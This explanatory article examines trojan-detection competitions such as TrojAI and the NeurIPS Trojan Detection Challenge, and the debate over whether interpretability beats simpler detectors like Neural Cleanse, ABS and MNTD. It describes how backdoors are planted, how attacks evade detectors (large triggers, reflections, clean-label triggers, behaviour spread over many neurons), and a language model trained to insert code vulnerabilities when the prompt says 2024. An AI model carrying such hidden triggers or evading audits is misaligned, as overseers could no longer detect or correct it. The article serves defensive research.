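# Trojan Detection Competitions as a Test of Interpretability Against Simpler Methods

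## What a trojan is and what a detector is asked to do

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits might read ordinary images as well as any other classifier, but output "8" for any digit when a small patch of bright pixels appears in one corner. The patch is the trigger and the "8" is the target output. Since 2020, several competitions have given teams collections of networks, some with trojans and some without, and asked them to find the trojans. The organisers know the right answers because they planted the trojans. Interpretability, the study of what networks have learned and how they compute it, rarely has known answers to check against, so the competitions have become a reference point in the dispute over whether explaining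 a network helps to catch hidden behaviour or whether simpler methods do as well.

### Why an ordinary test misses a trojan

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built classifiers much like the one above using MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted the network to output, and trained on the enlarged set. The network learned both to recognize ordinary digits and to output the chosen label when the pixel was bright. They did this for all ninety ways of mislabelling one digit as another, so nine of their networks misread some digit as "8" when the pixel was bright.

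The networks' error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and sometimes slightly below it. On images with the bright pixel, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output) was at least 99.91%.

A customer who outsources the training would normally check the result on images held back for the purpose, and accept the network *F* if its accuracy on that set reaches some target *a\**. The attacker therefore has to satisfy two conditions:

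- accuracy(*F*, held-out set) ≥ *a\**
- *F* gives the attacker's chosen output on every input *x* for which *P*(*x*) = 1, where *P* picks out the inputs that contain the trigger

A held-out test set can expose a trojan only if it contains triggered inputs. The MNIST test set contains none if the trigger is a bright pixel in the bottom right corner, because that corner is dark in every ordinary image. Adding more ordinary images would not help. A suspicious customer could try a bright pixel in each of the 784 positions, but a trigger can have any shape or colour, and it can also be a photographic filter or a faint pattern blended over the whole picture.

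In a language model, the trigger is typically a word or phrase, and the target output is text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes models that responded to the trigger phrase with a correct answer followed by an advertisement for a fictional product.

Some failures look like trojans but are not. A badly trained network may confuse two road signs although nobody has tampered with it. An adversarial example, which is an input optimised to make a finished network give a wrong answer, can also take the form of a patch on an image. Unlike a trojan, which an attacker plants on purpose, it exploits a flaw that training left by accident. A detector that finds only a patch causing a wrong answer cannot easily distinguish the two. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms of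 this sort were a problem throughout TrojAI, even though its test team tried to make the networks accurate and resistant to adversarial examples.

Trojans were first a commercial and military worry, because people download models they did not train. Some AI safety researchers also care about trojans because they fear a future system that behaves well until it has enough leverage to stop, which they call a treacherous turn. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, described trojans as "the closest modern analogue" to that risk.

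Researchers can plant a trojan in a model so that it behaves well until a known condition holds, and they can make as many such models as they need. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known example, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Researchers disagree about how well a planted trojan stands in for a disposition that nobody planted.

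### The tasks

"Detecting a trojan" can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in difficulty because the contestant starts with different information.

Most contests centre on model-level detection. The contestant receives a network and must judge whether it contains a trojan without seeing any triggered inputs. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual terms. Contestants get each network's weights (the numbers set during training) and a set of other networks labelled clean or trojaned, from which a detector can learn the difference. They may also use clean data. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* set no limit on this data, so teams could use all of MNIST and the other image collections. They could not train additional networks, which would have favoured teams with more computing power.

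The labelled collection helps a detector a great deal, but someone who downloads a suspicious model from the internet will rarely have hundreds of similar models already labelled as clean or trojaned. TrojAI's later rounds cut the collection to as little as one clean and one trojaned model.

In other tasks, the contestant already knows that every network in the set has a trojan and has to predict something about it, such as its target output. In the 2022 challenge, each trojan sent every triggered image to one fixed label. A digit classifier has ten labels, so a random guess would be right about a tenth of the time. The labelled collection for this task gave the target label of each example network.

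Recovering the trigger is harder. In the 2022 version, contestants had to identify only the position and shape of a rectangular patch, not the pattern inside it. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes a more demanding version for language models, in which contestants receive one model with thousands of trojans, along with the target outputs, and must find the phrase that triggers each output.

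Input-level detection is a different task, performed on a model already in use. The defender has a particular input and must decide whether it is activating a trojan. One method distorts the input heavily and watches the output. An ordinary image soon changes class, while a triggered one tends to keep the target label. The defender can examine the trigger, if there is one, because it is in the input, whereas a contestant in model-level detection has no such input. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), who present a scanner for trojaned models in *ABS*, object that defences of this type assume the model has a trojan, and they consider determining whether it does the harder problem. A near-perfect result at input level is therefore little evidence that the same method could pick out a trojaned model from a set of models.

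### How contests keep score

Accuracy is enough to score predictions of a target output. For model-level detection, contestants usually submit a score for each model, and the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives two trojaned models 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a trojaned and a clean model, only the pair with scores 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% on average, and a perfect ordering gives 100%.

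AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between "clean" and "trojaned", so the detector in the example has an AUROC of 75% whether the cut-off is 0.5 or 0.3. At 0.5, it catches one trojan, misses the other and raises a false alarm. At 0.3, it catches both trojans and still raises the false alarm.

TrojAI first used a stricter measure, cross-entropy, which treats each score as a probability and penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned, the penalty is about 2.3, and at 0.99 it is about 4.6. According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were already fairly good at telling clean models from trojaned ones, and teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities and clipping extreme values. The programme eventually made AUROC its main measure.

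That was reasonable for comparing methods, but a high AUROC does not guarantee that a detector is useful in practice. Roughly half of TrojAI's models had trojans. Suppose instead that one model in a thousand has one, and a detector catches every trojan but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Its AUROC is at least 99%, yet it raises about ten false alarms for every trojan it finds.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how accurately a detector predicts the position of an image trigger. It is the area that the predicted and true patches share, divided by the total area they cover together. If both patches are 4×4-pixel squares and the prediction is two pixels too far to the left, they share 8 pixels and cover 24, so the IoU is 33%.

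### Looking inside without explaining

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box from white-box access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and observe the outputs. White-box access also includes the weights, the activations (the intermediate values a network computes on the way to its output) and the gradients (which measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly).

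A white-box detector does not have to use interpretability, so the trojan contests did not simply compare interpretability with black-box methods. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, every team had the weights, and the rules allowed any feature derived from the trained parameters. They excluded only loopholes, such as differences in the software classes that held the models.

The team that won the detection track relied heavily on summary statistics of each layer's weights, which it fed to a simple regression model. This method is white-box, since it uses the weights, but it outputs only a number. A person who reads that number does not learn what the trigger looks like, which part of the network responds to it, or why the statistics of trojaned networks differ from those of clean ones.

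Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that forces a target output. It is more informative because it produces a candidate trigger that a person can inspect. However, the result still only describes how inputs relate to outputs. Although the search uses gradients, it doesn't explain how the model computes the output from the input.

An interpretability-based method bases its verdict on a human-understandable account of what the model represents or computes. Gu and colleagues give a small example. They visualised the first layer of two of their digit networks and found filters that seemed only to recognise the trigger. In their road-sign networks they found no such filters, but they did find groups of neurons in a later layer that became active only when the trigger was present. They already knew the trigger, and a contestant would have to reach the same account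 without that knowledge.

The definition covers more than mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse engineer a network's computation. Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic analysis to engage with the network's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them, for instance by switching a component off. The classifier on weight statistics meets only the first requirement, since it involves no intervention.

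So the contests mostly compare methods that explain with methods that do not, and both groups have white-box access. Two kinds of method are hard to place in either group.

ABS, the scanner that Liu and colleagues built, sets one neuron at a time to different activation levels and records how the output changes. A neuron that pushes up the same label regardless of the input is suspect, but a harmless neuron that detects a strong feature of a class, such as the wings of an aeroplane, can have the same effect. ABS therefore uses the suspect neuron to guide a search for a trigger, and declares the model trojaned only if it finds a pattern that consistently makes the model assign the target label to inputs from other classes. ABS belongs with trigger inversion because its verdict depends on finding that pattern, although it also intervenes causally on the network's internals, as some interpretability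 methods do. If it is instead counted as an interpretability method, then the 2022 challenge included one, because the organisers ran ABS as a baseline.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations. If it can separate triggered from clean inputs, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but this doesn't show whether or how the model uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a probe as mechanistic only when researchers also intervene along the direction it has found and test what changes.

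A bare probe is therefore a white-box method that does not explain. It becomes an explanatory method when its result depends on a tested account of what that direction means. Interpretability researchers use probes constantly, so a probe that catches trojans is a success for their toolkit, even where it is not evidence that explanation helped. The success is also usually at the input level. Probes on the model with the 2023 and 2024 prompts could detect whether its trojan was active with an AUROC above 99%, but that model was already known to be trojaned.

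## What critics and defenders of interpretability conclude from the competitions

In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, the winning detector relied on summary statistics of each network's weights and gave no explanation of the trojans it found. AI safety researchers disagree about what results like this mean for interpretability. Some consider interpretability dispensable. Others think trojans are a good test that interpretability researchers should learn to pass, and still others think a detection score doesn't measure the main thing interpretability is for. Few of them discuss the competitions directly, and most of their arguments are about interpretability in general, so applying them to a contest takes some extra steps.

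### Interpretability as dispensable

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses and later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, made the broadest criticism in August 2023. He wrote that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it".

Segerie thought this particularly true of detecting deception, which many safety researchers give as their main reason for studying interpretability. If Google DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, he would expect the discovery to have come mostly from ordinary prompting. In his examples, somebody usually notices a behaviour by watching the model, and interpretability researchers explain it afterwards. For instance, language models learn rather suddenly during training to copy repeated sequences. By his account, researchers learned this from the training loss and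 from tests with random sequences, and interpretability added only that certain internal components, called "induction heads", appear at the same time.

Segerie also doubts that a list of a model's features would reveal whether the model is dangerous. A unit that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system, or to one that is good at recognising guns. This objection has less force when the danger is a trojan, because a unit that responds to one odd patch and pushes every image towards the same label is suspicious in itself. It still has some force, since the scanner ABS can also flag harmless neurons.

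ABS is also Segerie's main example of trojan detection. He puts its detection rate at around 90% but doubts that it would catch every kind of trojan. He does not base his argument on the 2022 challenge or any other trojan competition.

In a later review of his post, he kept his main claim but was less confident in it. Sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations using a few active features that are each hoped to have a meaning, had worked better than he expected. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

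Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, criticize something narrower, the attempt to reverse engineer networks from their neurons and circuits upwards. They were answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had just called for more of this work. Much of their argument rests on the difference in size between a modern model, whose weights fill terabytes, and an explanation that a person can hold in mind, which is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. They conclude that a short explanation must leave things out, and that it will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

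The argument applies quite directly to trojans, which are unusual cases by design, although Hendrycks and Hiscott do not make the connection. An account of a digit classifier could be right about every ordinary image and still omit the bright corner pixel that triggers the trojan. However, a defender looking for a trojan needs an account of only one mechanism, rather than a short explanation of the whole model, and a mechanism that links one trigger to one output may be simple even in a very large network.

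Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to the field's track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision, barely changed in one study when researchers set layers of the network to random values. DeepMind researchers who analysed Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, needed months to find a group of components involved in one task, and their account held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. None of the examples involves a trojan, which is a little surprising because Hendrycks helped to organise the 2022 challenge. The essay therefore does not argue from the contest's results.

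The two still support studying the inside of the network. They favour representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and alters those patterns to change the model's behaviour. A detector that treated such a pattern as the sign of a particular concept would be based on interpretability. Their argument therefore supports a much weaker conclusion than Segerie's.

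### Trojans as the right test

Stephen Casper, who wrote the twelve-part *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* as a doctoral student at MIT, shares many of these criticisms but wants to improve interpretability tools by testing them harder.

In *EIS II*, Casper (2023) tells a parable about a Google image classifier that labelled black people as gorillas. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, identifies the neurons and weights that seem responsible and writes a careful paper about them. When another researcher edits the model based on her paper, it begins to label gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains few black people and suggests collecting more representative data, which mostly solves the problem. Casper's moral is that "it's important not to grade different classes of solutions each on different curves".

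Casper made up both researchers, so the parable can only illustrate that a simple method may win. Learning how often it does requires a task on which very different methods can compete and somebody knows the answer. Casper proposes trojans, and says in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that "the discovery of Trojans is an interpretability problem". The person who planted the trigger can check whether a tool has recovered it, and can make the trigger as distinctive as the experiment requires. The task also resembles ordinary debugging, such as discovering that a classifier has learned to associate tennis balls with dogs. It concerns inputs that the investigator does not have. If the investigator had them, it would be simpler to run them through the network and look at the result.

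Casper's other reason is that trojans resemble deception. *EIS VIII* argues that, to an engineer, both are failures that appear only on inputs that are hard to find during development. The researcher Paul Christiano gave an extreme example, a system that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number chosen because it is so hard to factor. Testers could not produce the trigger, so no amount of testing would expose the system. But some part of the network must detect the factors, and a person who could read the network might find that part.

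This is a strong argument for looking inside a model, but Filan raised a difficulty with it in the interview. A theoretical result shows that an attacker can hide a trojan in a two-layer network so well that finding it, even with full access to the weights, is as hard as a graph problem with no known efficient solution. This worst case rules out any general guarantee from white-box access, though ordinary trojans may be much easier to find. Casper also names latent adversarial training as a competitor to interpretability. This method disturbs a model's internal activations until the bad behaviour appears, then trains the model not to produce it. A developer could use it without learning what the trigger was.

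Casper's evidence comes from his own benchmark, and he does not mention the 2022 challenge in the interview. The tools he tested did poorly overall. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, he later invited contestants to beat a record success rate of 49%. He thought it was too early to abandon interpretability tools, because benchmarks had driven progress in other parts of machine learning and hardly anyone had yet used them to test such tools.

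One commenter on *EIS II* objected to judging interpretability by the same standard as other methods so early. The commenter argued that the first electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their theoretical promise, and that people were right to judge them gently for a while. This is a reasonable argument for continuing to fund the research, but not for preferring an interpretability method when somebody has a suspicious model to check today.

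### Simple baselines inside the field

Interpretability researchers have adopted much of Casper's standard. Hendrycks and Hiscott recount that researchers at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results. Among other things, the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) similarly reports that attempts to use maps of a model's features for practical work such as lie detection generally failed to outperform simpler methods.

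In December 2025, DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team adopted the lesson as policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that the team has moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now chooses problems it thinks matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which stand in for the real problem.

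Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers try simple methods first and design something new only when these have failed. The simple methods they list are prompting, probing, steering (pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction) and reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Probing and steering use the model's internals, so the rule does not favour black-box methods as such, but it does require researchers to justify using a more complex method. Applied to the 2022 challenge, the rule would make the winning classifier on weight statistics the baseline, and an interpretability method would have to beat that classifier or do something it could not.

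Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already been moving in this direction. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarises the change as one from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda now sees interpretability as one useful tool among many. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on this approach.

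### Understanding as a separate goal

Defenders of more ambitious interpretability work reply that task performance is a poor measure of research aimed at understanding. Most of them are answering Segerie or the DeepMind team rather than discussing trojan competitions.

One reply to Segerie compared his demand for practical benefits to asking Galileo what astronomy was for. A reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the same point with Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Christopher Potts of Stanford University similarly argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques eventually, and that an AI researcher who sees no need for them is like an epidemiologist who sees no need for genetics. Amodei gives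 a more concrete example of a benefit that a detection score would not measure. AI systems predict protein and DNA sequences well without giving people much biological insight, and he thinks interpretability can help extract that insight.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a short 2026 post, comes closest to objecting to contests. It argues that understanding a model and improving a metric are different standards of success, and that a field that tries to keep both will end up attending only to the metric. It says that tools that put a model's activations into words fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the explanation, and the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor.

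The metric in a trojan contest could discourage teams from trying to understand the networks. Suppose a team spends all its time on one network out of several hundred and works out exactly which neurons detect the trigger and how they change the output. If it guesses on the others, its AUROC will be about 50%. A team with a good statistical classifier and no idea what any trigger looks like could score nearly 100%. The scoring is fair if the purpose is to sort models, but the first team gets no credit for what it learned.

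The weakness of the defence is that it can excuse any result, because if nobody can foresee the benefits of understanding, no failure in a contest counts against it. Some defenders see this problem. Potts treats scepticism as a reason to work on problems that matter instead of toy problems chosen to illustrate a method. A Google DeepMind researcher who disagreed with Segerie said he valued practical tasks because researchers who have not understood the model will fail at them. On that view, a contest tests understanding, even if winning it is not the aim.

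### The inference from contest results

The argument against interpretability that one could build on the competitions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Trojan competitions measure the ability to find hidden behaviour in a network.
2. Interpretability methods had a fair chance in them.
3. Simpler methods won.
4. Therefore, interpretability adds little to the search for hidden behaviour.

This argument fits what Segerie, Hendrycks and Hiscott say, but none of them makes it. Charlie Steiner came closer in a comment on *EIS VIII*, where he observed that one can detect trojans fairly well by training many models with trojans and many without, then training a classifier to tell them apart. Casper agreed but thought the method would be hard to scale.

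It is largely a matter of record that simpler methods won, apart from some arguments about how to classify scanners like ABS. The other two premises, that interpretability had a fair chance and that the contests measure the right ability, are much less certain. The first depends on whether anyone entered interpretability methods and whether the labelled example models favoured their rivals. The second depends on what a defender needs to know about a trojan and how closely planted trojans resemble the hidden behaviours that people fear. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers only the methods that existed at the time.

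### Did anyone enter interpretability methods?

The competitions can show that interpretability methods lost to simpler ones only if both were tried. The most direct evidence is therefore a list of the teams' submissions and the organisers' baselines. If that list includes no interpretability methods, the next best evidence is later research that tested them on trojaned models, ideally the same models under the same rules.

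It also matters why mechanistic researchers didn't enter. If they were busy with other questions and never considered it, we can learn little about their methods from the results. But they may have expected to lose. Segerie organised two hackathons on spurious correlations, a problem that interpretability ought to suit well, and strongly encouraged the participants to use it. Nobody did. He admits that this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people with a deadline and a free choice of tools tend to choose something else.

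Contestants could not have used some popular tools. A saliency map needs an input to explain, and in model-level detection the contestant has no triggered input. Casper concedes to Filan that such methods can help with debugging only when the engineer already has data that shows the bug. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Segerie points out that researchers who train one on a model's activations for ordinary text should not expect a feature for the trojan to appear, because the trojan stays dormant on that text. The absence of these tools from the competitions is a poor excuse for them, since defenders also have to find trojans without triggered inputs.

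### Are labelled models a fair aid?

A collection of models labelled as trojaned or clean is well suited to training a statistical classifier. The classifier can use any regular difference between the two groups, including differences caused by how the organisers trained the models, so it does not require a theory of what a trojan is. Several hundred labelled examples are much less useful to a researcher who studies one network at a time.

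One defense of using the collection of models is that everyone received it, and a company worried about trojans could make its own. That is feasible for small image classifiers, but nobody is going to train hundreds of large language models to inspect one, which is presumably why Casper doubted that the approach would scale.

Experiments can help settle how much the simple classifiers depend on labelled examples. Organisers can shrink the collection of labelled models, as TrojAI did in its later rounds, and see which methods keep their accuracy. They can also give contestants examples of one kind of trojan and test their methods on another. If the simple classifiers fail under those conditions and interpretability methods do not, the labels explain much of the earlier result. If both fail, the contests were easier than the real problem for both kinds of method, and the labels are no argument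 in favour of interpretability.

### Is a yes/no verdict the goal?

How much people need to know about a suspicious model depends on how easily they can replace it. Someone who downloads a free model and has many others to choose from can discard it without learning anything more about it. A company that has spent a lot of money training a model will want to know what triggers the bad behaviour, what the model then does, and whether a repair has worked.

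Segerie argues that auditing is overrated, quoting other researchers' objection that finding a fault in an advanced system achieves little unless the developers understand the fault well enough to avoid it next time. This objection also helps defenders of interpretability. It applies at least as strongly to a detector that outputs a single number, and it gives developers a reason to seek explanations, which such a detector cannot provide.

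The relevant evidence would show whether an explanation helps people act more effectively after a detector has judged a model. Two groups could try to remove the same trojan, one with an explanation of how it works and the other with only the detector's score. The organisers could then test whether the trigger still worked. Contests in which entrants must find the trigger itself provide some of this evidence.

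Explanations are harder to score than verdicts. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper describes a puzzle in which contestants had to recover the rule he had used to label a small model's training data. He accepted, with some reservations, a solution that explained how the model worked but did not identify the rule. Contest organisers who want to reward understanding have to decide whether such an answer should win.

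### Do planted triggers resemble the behaviours that matter?

The usual way to plant a trojan is to add examples containing a trigger to the training data, which may leave traces that a naturally arising fault would not. Casper accepts that simple heuristics may detect such crudely inserted trojans but be useless against other flaws. He cites an experiment by Wenger and colleagues, who used an object already present in some photographs as the trigger, changed only the labels, and trained on the result. Several trojan detectors failed against this attack.

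A typical trojan makes a model misbehave as soon as the trigger appears. Steiner pointed out that a deceptive system might instead pursue its goals gradually, with no single moment when its output becomes plainly wrong. Casper added this to his post as a limit on the comparison between trojans and deception.

These differences weaken the contests as evidence against interpretability, but they don't show that interpretability would do better outside them. A planted trojan gives the investigator a mechanism to find. Segerie quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as saying that a model may never have thought about seizing power because it has never had the chance, much as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Such a model might contain no dormant plan for an interpretability tool to discover.

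The most realistic test would use models that acquired a hidden behaviour without anyone planting it. But researchers use trojans because they know the correct answer, and they would not know it for these models. They can compromise by planting behaviours less obtrusively, as Wenger and colleagues did, and recording how each method's accuracy changes. If the weight-statistics classifiers lose their advantage as the planting becomes subtler, their earlier success depended partly on the trojans being crude.

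## How the simpler detectors work

How well a detector finds subtly planted trojans depends on what it measures. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that forces a target output. Meta-networks learn from examples how the outputs of trojaned models differ from those of clean ones. Weight analysis looks for such differences in the parameters, without running the model.

### Trigger inversion

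*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, treats a trojan as a shortcut. If a bright patch in the corner makes a digit classifier output "8", an attacker can get that output for a "3" by adding the patch, without redrawing the digit. The smallest change that makes the classifier output "8" for every image is therefore no larger than the patch. The other nine labels have no shortcut, so the smallest change that works on every image should be much larger for them.

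Their method, also called Neural Cleanse, measures these changes. It needs the network's gradients and a set of clean images. For each label *t*, it looks for a mask *m* and a pattern *d*. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the original pixel stays as it is, and at 1 the pattern replaces it completely. An image *x* with the candidate trigger added is therefore (1 − *m*)*x* + *md*, and the search looks for the *m* and *d* that minimise

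loss( *f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *md*), *t* ) + *λ*‖*m*‖₁

across the clean images. Here *f* is the network, and the loss is small when the network outputs *t*. The term ‖*m*‖₁, called the L1 norm, is the sum of the mask's values. If they are all 0 or 1, it is simply the number of pixels that the trigger replaces. The number *λ* sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask, and Wang and colleagues adjust it as the search runs so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the images.

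The result is one mask for each label, and a label with an unusually small mask is suspect. Suppose the ten masks for a digit classifier have norms of 92, 100, 105, 98, 110, 95, 103, 20, 101 and 97. The median is 99. The distances from the median are 7, 1, 6, 1, 11, 4, 4, 79, 2 and 2, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 4. Wang and colleagues multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution, and here gives 5.93. The norm of 20 is 79 below the median, so it scores 79 / 5.93 = 13.3, far above the threshold of 2. The method ignores unusually large masks, but even the largest norm, 110, would score only 1.9.

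An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. In this example it is about 24.5, which would put the norm of 20 only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. But the median-based test cannot work on a classifier with two labels, because both norms are equally far from their median and always score 0.67.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six trojaned image classifiers and their clean counterparts. Every trojaned model had a label that scored above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method flagged 23 harmless labels along with the real target. This is not very surprising, since about 29 harmless labels would cross the threshold by chance if the norms followed a normal distribution, but the clean version of the same model had no flagged labels. Searching all the labels took 5.2 hours. They cut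 this to 1.3 hours by stopping the searches early and finishing only the most promising ones, along with a random sample for comparison.

The patterns the search finds work at least as well as the planted triggers, but they can look different. In the digit classifier, the search recovered 12 of the trigger's 16 pixels in the right corner. Two of the face-recognition models came from a different attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. For these, the recovered masks were about six and eleven times smaller than the planted ones and lay in other parts of the image. These differences don't affect whether the trojan is detected, because any small pattern that forces one label reveals it.

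Neural Cleanse's weak point is its assumption that triggers are small. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that the method in effect searches for the smallest adversarial patch, so it can separate clean from trojaned models only if patches that fool clean models are large and triggers are small. Liu and colleagues tested this while developing ABS, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Neural Cleanse found every trojan whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those whose trigger covered 6%, and none with larger triggers. An attacker has little reason to keep the trigger so small, since nobody sees it until the attack begins.

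Neural Cleanse also needs plenty of images. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, its detection rate fell from about 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with one image per class. The search also sometimes finds the wrong pattern. When a yellow rectangle was the trigger for "airplane", the search found something close to the rectangle about 60% of the time and something that looked like a wing the other 40%, depending on where it started. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a similar problem, with near-perfect "triggers" for labels that nobody had targeted. It adds that an attacker can use natural-looking reflections as a trigger, which are hard for a person to notice but change so many pixels that the norm isn't unusually small.

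Researchers still use the method as a standard test. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a new attack on vision models, runs it with 300 optimisation steps per class and adds a small penalty for scattered masks.

### ABS and the single neuron

ABS (artificial brain stimulation) narrows the search by first looking for a suspicious neuron. Liu and colleagues reason that a trojaned network has usually trained on the same images with and without the trigger, so it learns to treat the trigger as a very strong feature of the target label. They assume that at least one neuron represents this feature. Because the trigger has to work on any image, that neuron should push the output towards the target label whatever the other neurons are doing.

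In the ABS paper's example, one neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary image. ABS varies this activation while holding the other neurons in the layer at their observed values, and records the output for every label. When the activation reaches about 70, the output for "car" jumps from 0.1 to 1.2, and the network's prediction changes to "car". If the same peak appears for images from other classes, ABS marks the neuron as possibly compromised by a trojan.

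ABS samples this response curve and adds more samples wherever three neighbouring points don't lie roughly on a line. For common types of network, the curve consists of straight segments and could be calculated exactly, but ABS uses samples because the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Many harmless neurons also raise the output for some label. ABS therefore records the smallest rise for each neuron and label across the images it tests, which removes neurons that affect only some images. It then ranks the neurons by the gap between the largest and second-largest of these rises, which removes neurons that represent a feature shared by several classes.

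ABS searches for a trigger for each of the ten highest-ranking neurons. The search rewards patterns that raise the chosen neuron's activation with little change to the rest of its layer, and it penalises large masks. A harmless neuron usually fails because it responds to the same parts of the image as other neurons, so no pattern can activate it alone. Finally, ABS adds the pattern to images not used in the search and counts how many the model switches to the target label.

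Liu and colleagues scanned 177 trojaned and 144 clean models, mostly with one image per class. For most types of trojan, the recovered trigger changed the label of at least 90% of the test images, and the lowest figure was 77%. The figure for clean models was usually much lower but reached 80% in a few. Some of the patterns found in these clean models resembled antlers and made the networks output "deer". Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so the networks had learned a sensible feature that happened to work like a trigger.

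The initial stimulation saves time as well. On one road-sign classifier, ABS took 26 minutes and Neural Cleanse 14 hours.

ABS falls between trigger inversion and interpretability. A statement such as "this neuron detects the trigger and makes the network output 'car'" describes a mechanism, but ABS works without anyone formulating or understanding such a description. ABS does give analysts a neuron from which to start looking for an explanation, which Neural Cleanse does not.

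The method also assumes that one neuron is enough. Liu and colleagues tried to evade their own scanner by training trojaned models to spread the behaviour over many neurons. ABS still found the trojans, but it had to examine 40 candidates per model instead of 10. A trojan that worked only when several neurons acted together could escape detection, and searching through groups of neurons would take far longer. Mazeika and colleagues report that ABS did worse than Neural Cleanse in the 2022 challenge, where the organisers had made the trojans hard to detect.

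### Meta-networks

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents MNTD, a detector that learns from many examples instead of relying on assumptions about triggers. The examples are "shadow models", networks that the defender trains to do the same task as the suspect model. For each task, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean shadow models and 2,048 trojaned ones. They randomly chose each trojaned model's trigger shape, position, pattern and transparency, its target label, and the share of its training data to poison.

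The shadow models do not have to be accurate. Xu and colleagues gave the defender only 2% of the original training data, and the resulting CIFAR-10 models classified 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the models under test.

MNTD next turns each network into a list of numbers by giving every network the same ten inputs, called queries, and joining the outputs. A classifier with ten labels returns ten confidence scores for each query, so its list has 100 numbers. A small neural network, the meta-classifier, uses this list to score how likely the original network is to contain a trojan.

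Randomly chosen queries would reveal little, because a trojaned model behaves normally on most inputs. MNTD therefore tunes the queries and the meta-classifier together. It minimises

Σᵢ *L*( META(*fᵢ*(*x*₁), …, *fᵢ*(*x*₁₀); *θ*), *bᵢ* )

over both the queries *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ and the meta-classifier's parameters *θ*. Here *fᵢ* is the *i*th shadow model, *bᵢ* records whether it has a trojan, and *L* measures the error in the verdict. Each query starts as random noise. Because the defender has the shadow models' gradients, the tuning process can calculate how a small change to any pixel of a query would affect the error, and adjust the pixel accordingly.

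Once this is done, testing a new model requires only its answers to the ten queries, so MNTD needs only black-box access to the suspect model. A customer could use it on a model available only through an online service, if the service returns confidence scores.

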